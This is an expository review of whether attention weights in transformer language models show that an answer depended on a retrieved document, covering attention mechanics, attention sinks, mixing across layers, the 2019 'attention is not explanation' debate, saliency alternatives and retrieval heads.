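# Does attention to a document show that a language model used it?

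## What attention weights are and what it means to use a document

Attention is the operation that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, uses to carry information from one part of a text to another. Each time the model updates its internal representation of a word, it gives that word and every earlier one an attention weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1. They are easy to record and to draw as a heat map over the text. So when a model answers a question from documents found by a search, people tend to look at the weights and conclude that the answer is based on whichever passage received the most weight.

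*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) stated an assumption that many papers had left implicit, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. Whether that holds for a retrieved document depends on what the weights multiply, where surplus weight goes, and what information a position in the text still holds when the model attends to it.

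### How a transformer reads text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. A token is typically a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as examples of possible tokens. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

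Each token begins as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In each layer, many parallel attention heads add information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output. Only attention moves content between tokens, which is why Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, consider it the natural thing to study. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last position's vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the logits become probabilities.

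The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, has 126 layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads in all.

A single head works as follows. From the running representation of the token under update, it computes a query vector *q*. From that token and every earlier one it computes a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. All three come from multiplying the running representation by matrices that training has fixed. Then:

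```
score(i, j)  =  q_i · k_j / √d
a(i, j)      =  exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))      (m = 1 … i)
output(i)    =  ( Σ_j a(i, j) · v_j ) · W_O
```

The score is high when the query and key point in the same direction. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, called attention weights. In the third line, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the products, passes the sum through an output matrix *W_O*, and adds the result to the running representation. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still writes a head's contribution in this form.

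Queries and keys determine how much an attention head takes from each position, while values determine what it takes. Because separate matrices produce them, a token with a large weight can have a small or irrelevant value vector.

### Retrieved documents and the simplest check

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents, and the model answers a question with those documents in its input. An agent works in several steps, calling tools such as search and acting on what they return. For example, it might look up a company's refund policy, read it and then issue a refund. Whoever is responsible for the agent will want to know whether the policy affected the decision to issue the refund.

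A grounding check is any test of whether an answer rests on the supplied documents. The simplest one based on attention needs four steps:

1. Take one head and one token of the answer, and add up the weights on all tokens of the passage. This sum is the attention mass on the passage.
2. Repeat for every head and every answer token.
3. Average the results.
4. Compare the average with a threshold, and call the answer grounded in the passage if it is higher.

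With two heads and two answer tokens, the four sums might be 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. Their average is 0.25, so the answer would pass a threshold of 0.2.

*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) uses a similar procedure to discard useless documents. It adds up the weights on each retrieved document and averages over 16 heads, but it uses attention from the question's tokens, before the model has written anything. It then ranks the documents by score and keeps them from the top down until the running total, which includes the weight on the instruction, reaches 0.95, or until the next document scores below 0.01. This cut the input to about a seventeenth of its original size and raised accuracy by 1.9 points compared with supplying every document.

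That is good evidence that attention can sort relevant documents from irrelevant ones, but Luo and colleagues had to train the attention layer to do this. The untrained weights still gave irrelevant documents high scores, especially when every document was irrelevant. This is unsurprising, because softmax weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant. A document's relevance to the question is also different from its role in the answer.

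### What "used the document" can mean

Suppose someone asks a language model when a museum closes on Fridays. A search step finds the museum's web page, which gives nine o'clock, and the model answers "nine o'clock". Did the model use the page?

In one sense it did if the page was in the input at all. Call this access. A system log settles it.

In another sense, a language model used a document if the document says what the model's answer says. This is support, a relation between two texts. A person can check it by reading both, without examining the model or knowing which model wrote the answer.

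Dependence means that without the page, the answer would have been different, or at least less likely. If the museum has closed at nine for years and plenty of training text mentions it, the model may have answered from parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training, and would have given the same answer without the page. There is then access and support but no dependence. An answer can also depend on a page that does not support it, as when the model mistakes the Saturday hours for the Friday ones.

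Dependence has a natural measure:

```
dependence on P  =  Pr(answer | question, all passages)
                  − Pr(answer | question, all passages except P)
```

Ferrando and colleagues give the same definition for single tokens: take the token out, compare the probabilities, and if nothing changes, conclude that it had no influence. (Taking evidence out raises difficulties of its own, which belong with the ablation methods built on the idea.)

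Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, describe an attention weight as the proportion read from an item. That is not by definition any of these three things, and it leaves open how strongly the item supports a prediction, since a passage can closely resemble the question without containing an answer. In a system that picks out supporting passages, they trained an extra multiplier, between 0.05 and 1, for each weighted value vector. After training, the multiplier averaged 0.89 for passages that held the evidence and about 0.5 for distractors, so it scaled down the distractors that attention had let through more than it did the evidence. The ranking score rose only from 0.911 to 0.914, so the uncorrected weights had done little harm on that task.

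When people propose using attention to tell whether a model used a document, they usually mean "used" in the sense of dependence. Support is enough for a reader who only wants to know when the museum closes, but an overseer usually wants to know what the system will do next time. If an agent's refund decisions never depended on the policy document, updating the document won't change them, and the agent will go on applying the old rule while citing the new text. A decision may also have depended on something the agent doesn't cite, such as a forum post it came across along the way, in which case a reviewer who studies the cited policy is studying the wrong text.

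### A large weight can carry a small contribution

Take one head at the moment the model produces its answer, with two passages in view, and for simplicity let each passage be a single token. Passage A gets a weight of 0.8 and passage B a weight of 0.2. Their value vectors differ in how far they would push up the logit of the answer if they had the head's full weight:

| Passage | Attention weight | Push of its value vector | Contribution |
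|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

Passage B moves the answer 7.5 times as much as passage A. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would attribute 80% of the head's effect on the answer to A, which supplied about 12% of it.

Each vocabulary token has a direction in the model's vector space, given by a column of the final matrix. To calculate the "push", Ferrando and colleagues multiply the attended token's value vector by the output matrix, take the dot product with the answer's direction, and scale the result by the attention weight. If the result is negative, the head's attention to the passage makes the answer less likely. This calculation covers only the head's direct effect on the answer. Later layers also process the head's output and may amplify or cancel it.

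Researchers had been puzzled by the large weights that BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, gives to the marker separating two passages. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of the vectors that BERT's attention weights multiply. The marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled and the marker contributed little, as in the example. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and the lengths typically stayed within about 22% of the average.

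*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) warns that tokens with low weights can have much larger value vectors. That seems to be uncommon for ordinary text in newer models. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and found that value vectors within a head have similar lengths, apart from the first token's. A thirtyfold gap like the one between 0.1 and 3.0 would then have to come mostly from direction, since a vector of normal length does not push the answer at all if it points at right angles to it. Correcting the weights for vector length, the easiest repair, would therefore leave most of such a gap in place.

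### Attention sinks

The first token was the exception because, in most language models, it receives a lot of attention whatever it is. Often it is just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the first token's share of attention at 20 to 50% in some cases. Barbero and colleagues measured almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. In that model, 78% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

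The concentration of attention on the first token, called an attention sink, depends little on the content of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so on natural text and 91% on random tokens. The best-supported explanation is the rule that weights must sum to 1. When no token matches a head's query, the weight must still go somewhere, and the first token is always available. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that drops this rule, no sinks appeared.

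Barbero and colleagues show this in a single head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, which acts as a sink. The marker's value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing. Mudarisov and colleagues found short sink vectors in all five models they studied, with median lengths between 0.05 and 0.30 of a typical vector in the same head.

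If heads place 0.8 of their weight on the first token (the sink) on average, all passages together can receive at most 0.2, so the simple grounding check with a threshold of 0.25 would reject every answer, including one copied word for word from a document. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights removes this limit but exaggerates the contribution of inactive heads. If a head places 0.99 of its weight on the sink, rescaling inflates the remaining 0.01, which may be noise, until it counts as much as the weight of a head that attends strongly to the passage.

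Leaving out the sink also assumes that it has no effect on the output, which is only roughly true. Luo and colleagues saw the weight on the first token rise as the retrieved documents became less relevant, so the sink's share carries some information about relevance. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, cites recent analysis that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. Sinks also aren't always at the start. Gu and colleagues mention earlier observations of sinks on words with little meaning and no fixed position. When one of these words falls inside a retrieved passage, the passage gains attention mass unrelated to its content.

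### Mixing between tokens

Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they keep information from spreading too freely. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a text and traced the effect through Gemma 7B. When they removed the opening marker, which also removed the sink, the change disturbed the representations of the other tokens much more.

Even with sinks, information does spread between positions, so attention weight and use can differ for another reason. A head in the twentieth layer reads the running representations at each position rather than the original words, and heads in the previous nineteen layers have already added information from other positions to those representations. The representation at position 57, for example, contains word 57 plus everything added there since. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the underlying fact as a proposition that the residual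 stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions.

Barbero and colleagues also derive a bound that shows how influence accumulates. The sensitivity of one token's final representation to another token's starting vector is at most

```
C^L  ×  Σ over all paths  ( weight in layer 1 × weight in layer 2 × … × weight in layer L )
```

where *L* is the number of layers, *C* is a constant, each weight is a total over the heads of its layer, and a path may also stay at the same position from one layer to the next. The weight that a heat map displays for one head in one layer is a part of one factor in such a product. Influence can travel from passage A to a position in passage B in an early layer, and from there to the answer in a late one. The late layer's weights then show only B.

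In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens by testing how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

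Two of their other results make this mixing less of a concern. A simple learned mapping could still recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time, even when most of the vector's content came from other positions. Most of that content also came from nearby tokens, which is reassuring for a check that works on whole passages, because mixing within a passage does not change which passage is credited. However, the sequences averaged only 58 tokens and BERT is a small model by present standards, so the proportions may well be different for a long input full of documents.

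Content that moves from one passage to another, or collects in places nobody thinks of as evidence, would mislead a check. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) looked for such places by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal vectors of a single token. Punctuation marks and words such as "the" gave the best reconstructions; nouns were among the worst. Deleting function words and punctuation also hurt performance. On a test that hides facts in long irrelevant text, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 38.8% to 30.7% without these tokens, and to 36.0% when GPT-4o removed only those it judged harmless to remove. Part of the drop may be because models rarely encounter text with such words missing. The reconstruction result does not have that problem, but it shows only that the context is present in these tokens, not that the model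 draws on it there.

In a model that writes text from left to right, tokens can attend only to earlier text, so information from an early passage can be carried into later passages, the question if it comes last, and whatever the model has already written. When the model produces its answer, the attention weight may fall on the full stop that closes passage B, or on a line of the model's own notes, even though the content that decides the answer came from passage A. Adding up the weights on each passage's tokens would then miss the answer's dependence on A and, in the first case, wrongly attribute the answer to B.

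## The view that attention does not explain a model's answer

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued from experiments that attention is not explanation, and mixing between positions was already a suspected reason. Their networks were much simpler than a language model. An encoder turned each word of a text into a vector, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so a word's vector could contain information from any other word before the attention layer was applied.

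In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on seven text-classification datasets, on questions about news articles and short invented stories, and on pairs of sentences where the network had to decide whether one followed from the other.

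### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient is how much the prediction changes per small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how far the prediction moves when that word alone is deleted. They ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Where a dataset has two classes, the ranges below cover both.

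| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The question-answering tasks, which most resemble answering from a document, had some of the lowest values.

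The weights agree with the gradient much better in the last column, which shows the averaging encoder. This encoder processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains nothing about its neighbours. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weaker agreement, because each of its vectors may reflect the whole text, while the heat map assigns that vector's weight to a single word. The comparison is fairer for classification than for questions, because the averaging encoder answered questions much less accurately.

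Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within the year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, but found this part convincing and did not challenge it. Neely and colleagues later found, in 2021, that a range of importance measures hardly agree with one another. They concluded, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, that disagreement with one such measure proves little, since that measure may itself be wrong. This objection weakens the result but does not overturn it. In Jain and Wallace's networks, gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, except on the sentence pairs. Faulty measures also wouldn't explain why agreement rises so much when only the encoder changes.

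As Jain and Wallace acknowledge, Kendall's tau counts every pair of words, including hundreds that hardly matter. Attention might therefore agree with the other measures on the few most important words even when tau is low. A check that adds up the attention weights on a whole passage needs only those few words to fall in the right passage.

### Different weights, same prediction

Next, Jain and Wallace left the word vectors alone and shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times. The median change in the prediction was often tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight.

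For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for questions). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the difference they found was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive in both cases. The main exception was hospital records that the network classed as showing diabetes, where different weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the disease.

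It is easy to see why such weights exist. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single number:

```
score  =  Σ_t  α_t · s_t
```

Here α_t is the attention weight on word *t*, and s_t is the score that this word's vector would give if it had all the weight. Suppose three words have scores of 4, 1 and 2.5. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an overall score of 2.5, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1, which fall on entirely different words. The film reviews average 179 words, so a typical review has about 179 weights that can be adjusted to match a single score.

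Yet in this example the original weights describe the calculation correctly. If the first word is missing and the second takes over its weight, the score drops from 2.5 to 1. The alternative weights show that the network could have reached the same prediction another way, not that it reached this one without the first word. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly object that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They also object that no trained network had produced the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had set from outside, separately for each text.

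One of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, which Chaszczewicz reproduces, is closer to the case of retrieved documents. In a two-sentence story, John goes to the garden and Sandra goes to the garden. Asked where Sandra is, the network puts most of its attention weight on the "garden" in Sandra's sentence. Moving that weight to the "garden" in John's sentence leaves the answer almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this unsurprising, since the word is the same. But two retrieved passages can also contain the same answer, and then a reader can't tell from the answer alone which passage the model took it from.

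### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on six of the two-class datasets, with the same kind of BiLSTM. They first trained networks with equal weights on all words. If such a network does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and rearranging the weights proves nothing. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They set these last two datasets aside, but still had to answer Jain and Wallace's results on the other four.

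Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights hardly changed on short film-review sentences, but they changed a lot on records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records look less remarkable. It is also a problem for reading the weights as reasons, since networks trained in the same way gave different weights.

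The third test used a simple diagnostic model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours and then averages the results using weights supplied from outside. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared several sources for these weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
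| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the diagnostic model learned for itself, so they pick out words that are useful for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM's prediction for a given patient depended on those words. A word can be a good clue to the diagnosis in general and still make no difference to that prediction.

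The adversarial network in the last row comes from the fourth test, which addresses the objection that the weights were set from outside. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. They partly succeeded, as the adversarial networks' F1 scores stayed within 0.01 of the original on all four datasets, with average attention divergences between 0.41 and 0.51. Moving the weights further usually reduced accuracy more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested, though it hardly lowered accuracy on the review sentences.

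The diagnostic model did much worse with the adversarial weights than with the BiLSTM's own weights on every dataset except anaemia, and on both sets of film reviews it did worse even than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary training produces more meaningful weights. They accept that the result also confirms the sceptics' central point, that a network can predict just as well while giving high attention weights to unhelpful words. Good accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a heat map shows what the network relied on.

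### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They ignored the encoder's earlier processing. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. The tasks were to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings, with five to ten possible classes.

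Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which supports attention as an explanation. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In networks that attend to whole sentences, 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept their class with either sentence removed. This is partly because documents are redundant, so if several sentences of a question are clearly about sport, removing one changes little.

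They therefore removed items one after another until the decision flipped, and compared four orders of removal: by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. The attention order was often better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order.

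The gradient has an advantage in this test because it estimates how the decision changes when the weight changes, which is roughly what the test measures. It corresponds to the "push" of a value vector in the earlier example of passages A and B, and the weight multiplied by the gradient corresponds to the contribution. That product often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

The encoder again affected the results, with decisions flipping sooner when each vector drew only on a few neighbouring words and much sooner when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance. They warn that their method would not transfer directly to a language model, where almost any change might alter the next word, so a flipped decision would be weak evidence of importance.

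### Tasks that need attention

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) responded to both sceptical papers that classifying a single text is the wrong task for testing whether attention explains a model's answer. In such a task, a word's weight depends only on its own vector and on fixed parameters. The attention layer then just scales each word up or down, which the rest of the network can largely do instead. In question answering, the weights also depend on the question.

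Researchers gave every word equal attention weight in trained networks. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on film reviews, by 42.9 points on sentence pairs, and by 55.9 points, from 63.4 to 7.5, on questions about news articles. In translation, the standard quality score dropped from 31.3 to about 2. The performance of the transformer BERT also fell substantially when they shuffled its attention weights, even when it had only one text to classify.

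Retrieval-augmented generation belongs with the question-answering tasks, so the finding that shuffling attention weights has little effect on film-review classification tells us little about it. But a network's output can depend on its attention weights as a whole even if the largest weight doesn't mark the decisive evidence. Jain and Wallace's low correlations for news questions also come from question answering. Vashishth and colleagues partly address this problem. They found that setting the highest weight to zero, rather than a random one, changed the output substantially in question answering and translation, but only slightly in single-text classification. The two results are compatible if attention tends to identify the most important item correctly but is unreliable for the many items with low weights.

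### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, distinguishes plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, from faithful ones, which capture how the model actually reached its decision.

When the model reads the museum's web page and answers "nine o'clock", a heat map that highlights the Friday hours is plausible. But if the model would have given the same answer from memory, the map is not a faithful account of why it answered. A map that highlights a full stop near the end of the page looks like nonsense, but it could be faithful if the model had collected information about the opening hours at that position.

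Vashishth and colleagues tested whether attention weights that look sensible to people also matter to a network's accuracy. Annotators judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, they approved of the original weights 84% of the time. Shuffled weights mostly looked meaningless to them, yet shuffling lowered the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On questions about short stories, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%. The annotators' approval of the original weights was high on both tasks, so it could not be used to tell on which task the weights mattered.

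Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on which kind of explanation someone wants, plausible or faithful. If a plausible explanation is enough, the existence of others is not a problem. If the aim is to find the one true link between input and output, they agree that the adversarial networks should concern researchers. An overseer who asks whether an agent's refund decision depended on the policy document wants a faithful explanation, and a plausible one may do harm by making the question seem settled.

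### Measures built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention for this at all. In most of the papers they read, the goal was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for that goal. Two of the simplest are:

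```
gradient × input:   ∇f(x_i) · x_i
occlusion:          f(x) − f(x with x_i set to zero)
```

Here *f* is the model's output for the class in question and *x_i* is the input vector of word *i*. Both formulas cover the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step, when a word's vector may already contain information from other words. Saving computation is a weak reason to use attention instead, because a gradient needs only one extra backward pass through the network. Occlusion needs more, with a separate run for each word. Bastings and Filippova also point out that researchers were judging attention by its agreement with gradients, and so might as well use the gradients. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who in 2020 trained models to show little attention to words that the models relied on.

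Saliency methods have problems too. Bastings and Filippova note that some give unreliable results, and that deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment on image classifiers in which Adebayo and colleagues found that only two of the saliency methods they tested fully passed their checks. The others produced much the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything. So the argument gives a good reason to prefer methods that measure influence on the output, but each method still needs to be tested.

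### Whether heat maps help people

A faithful heat map might still be of little use to the person looking at it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) showed 180 people the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Eight groups also saw explanations, each from a different method, and a ninth group saw none. The participants then predicted when the network would be right or wrong.

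The five groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. People who saw which concepts had influenced the network, or what change to the picture would have changed its answer, did better. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

The experiment is narrower than the title suggests, because none of the five heat maps showed attention weights. They came from saliency and related methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the alternatives to attention that Bastings and Filippova discuss. The study is therefore evidence against giving people heat maps over the input, whatever method produces them. It provides no evidence about an automatic check that turns attention weights into a score. Predicting errors on bird photographs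 also differs from judging whether an answer is based on a document.

### From small classifiers to language models

Reviews from 2026 treat the dispute as open and place the burden of proof on those who claim that attention explains a model's answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the sceptics' result as non-uniqueness, meaning that the same output can come from different attention weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that attention scores may help people understand a model without explaining its output. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by changing the model. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) avoids the dispute by replacing attention heads with short programs and measuring the effect on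 the model's performance.

These summaries can make the models in the old studies sound more like current ones than they were. Kadem and Zheng, for example, say Serrano and Smith compared BERT's attention heads, but Serrano and Smith tested no transformers and listed this among their limitations. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) also note that earlier studies mostly used classifiers. They tested small language models and found no clear gain from raising the attention on words such as "the" and "of".

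Some of the sceptics' evidence is weaker for transformers. A BiLSTM carries information between words by itself, so it may not depend much on its attention layer. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, so the model cannot do without it. Alternative attention weights that produce the same output are also harder to find for a language model, because they would have to reproduce a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step of the answer, rather than the single number that a two-class network produces.

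The mixing problem applies fully here too. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced token vectors through transformer models and found that by the middle layers the vectors were much less similar to their starting values. The attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the token vectors or swapped positions, so a sensible-looking map is poor evidence of what the model used. They also conclude that later vectors no longer stand for particular tokens. That goes too far, because a vector can change a great deal and still identify its token, as Brunner and colleagues found for BERT.

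One response to mixing is to follow attention through all the layers. Attention rollout, a method from Abnar and Zuidema, averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself, then multiplies the results across layers. This captures indirect routes that a single layer's heat map misses. Their related method treats attention as a flow through a network. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that this second method agrees better with gradient and removal scores than raw weights do. Both methods use only the weights, so they cannot detect when a value vector contributes nothing.

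The networks of 2019 also had only one set of attention weights, or two if they attended first to words and then to sentences. A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and each produces new weights for every token of the answer. If one head stops attending to a passage, others may supply the same information, so the passage may matter even if changing that head's weights has no effect. Averaging over all heads gives equal weight to a head that copies the answer and one that attends mostly to the first token. Using attention to measure evidence use therefore requires deciding which heads count, for instance by learning a weight for each.

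## The view that the right attention heads do show use

People who defend attention as a sign that a model used a document claim that some heads track the text the model draws on, and that experiments can show which ones. They look only at certain heads, or weight each head by how informative it is, rather than averaging over all of them.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report on an American football match and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote the added sentence, head 4 in layer 19 gave high attention weights to "27", "21" and "25" in the report, while head 22 in layer 6 gave high weights to apparently unrelated words. The token with the highest average weight across all heads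 seemed arbitrary.

### Retrieval heads

In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to find heads that copy from the input. It uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short answer (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask a question that only the needle answers. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head's highest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that a head copies in this sense, averaged over many tests:

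```
retrieval score(h)  =  needle tokens that head h copies / all tokens in the needle
```

If the needle has ten tokens and the head gives its highest weight to the right token four times, the score is 0.4. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use a threshold of 0.1 for retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 in Qwen3 8B. Few heads qualify as retrieval heads, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, put the share below 5%.

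A high score shows that a head's attention coincides with copying, but the copying may not depend on the head. To test whether it does, researchers switch off the highest-scoring heads and check whether the model can still find the needle. The model gets worse at finding it, but how much worse depends on how they chose the heads.

Ma and Okazaki trained a model to prefer the answers it gave with its retrieval heads intact over those it gave to the same instructions with these heads switched off. On HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7, and its score for writing with citations from 3.1 to 5.3. Training with random heads switched off instead raised the average only to 47.0. With Qwen3 8B, training with random heads switched off did slightly better at that length (45.9 against 45.6), though worse at the four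 shorter ones. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads. If they are right, a handful of heads may be enough to follow the evidence in one model but not in another.

### Query-focused retrieval heads

The original retrieval score rewards only word-for-word copying, so a head that attends to the right sentence while the model paraphrases it scores zero. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured something broader, the attention that a head sends from the question to the documents known to contain the evidence:

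```
query-focused score(h)  =  attention mass of head h on the evidence documents,
                           averaged over the tokens of the question
```

Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to find the heads. The method requires knowing which messages hold the evidence, but it doesn't require knowing the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then switched off 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. When they chose the heads by the query-focused score, the model failed the needle test almost completely. When they chose them by the original retrieval score, the model did much better, even though that score comes from the needle test itself. The two sets of 32 shared only eight heads.

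They also ranked the chat messages by attention mass, using different sets of heads. The table gives the percentage of relevant messages that ranked near the top.

| Heads used for the ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Original retrieval heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The choice of heads matters, and it seems to matter more in a larger model. In another comparison on the same data, a ranking method that uses all heads found 78.2% of the relevant messages with Llama 3.1 8B but 45.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. With query-focused heads, the figure fell only from 85.6% to 77.5%. The selection is also fairly stable, since three separate samples of 128 questions gave lists of 64 heads that shared at least 50 with one another.

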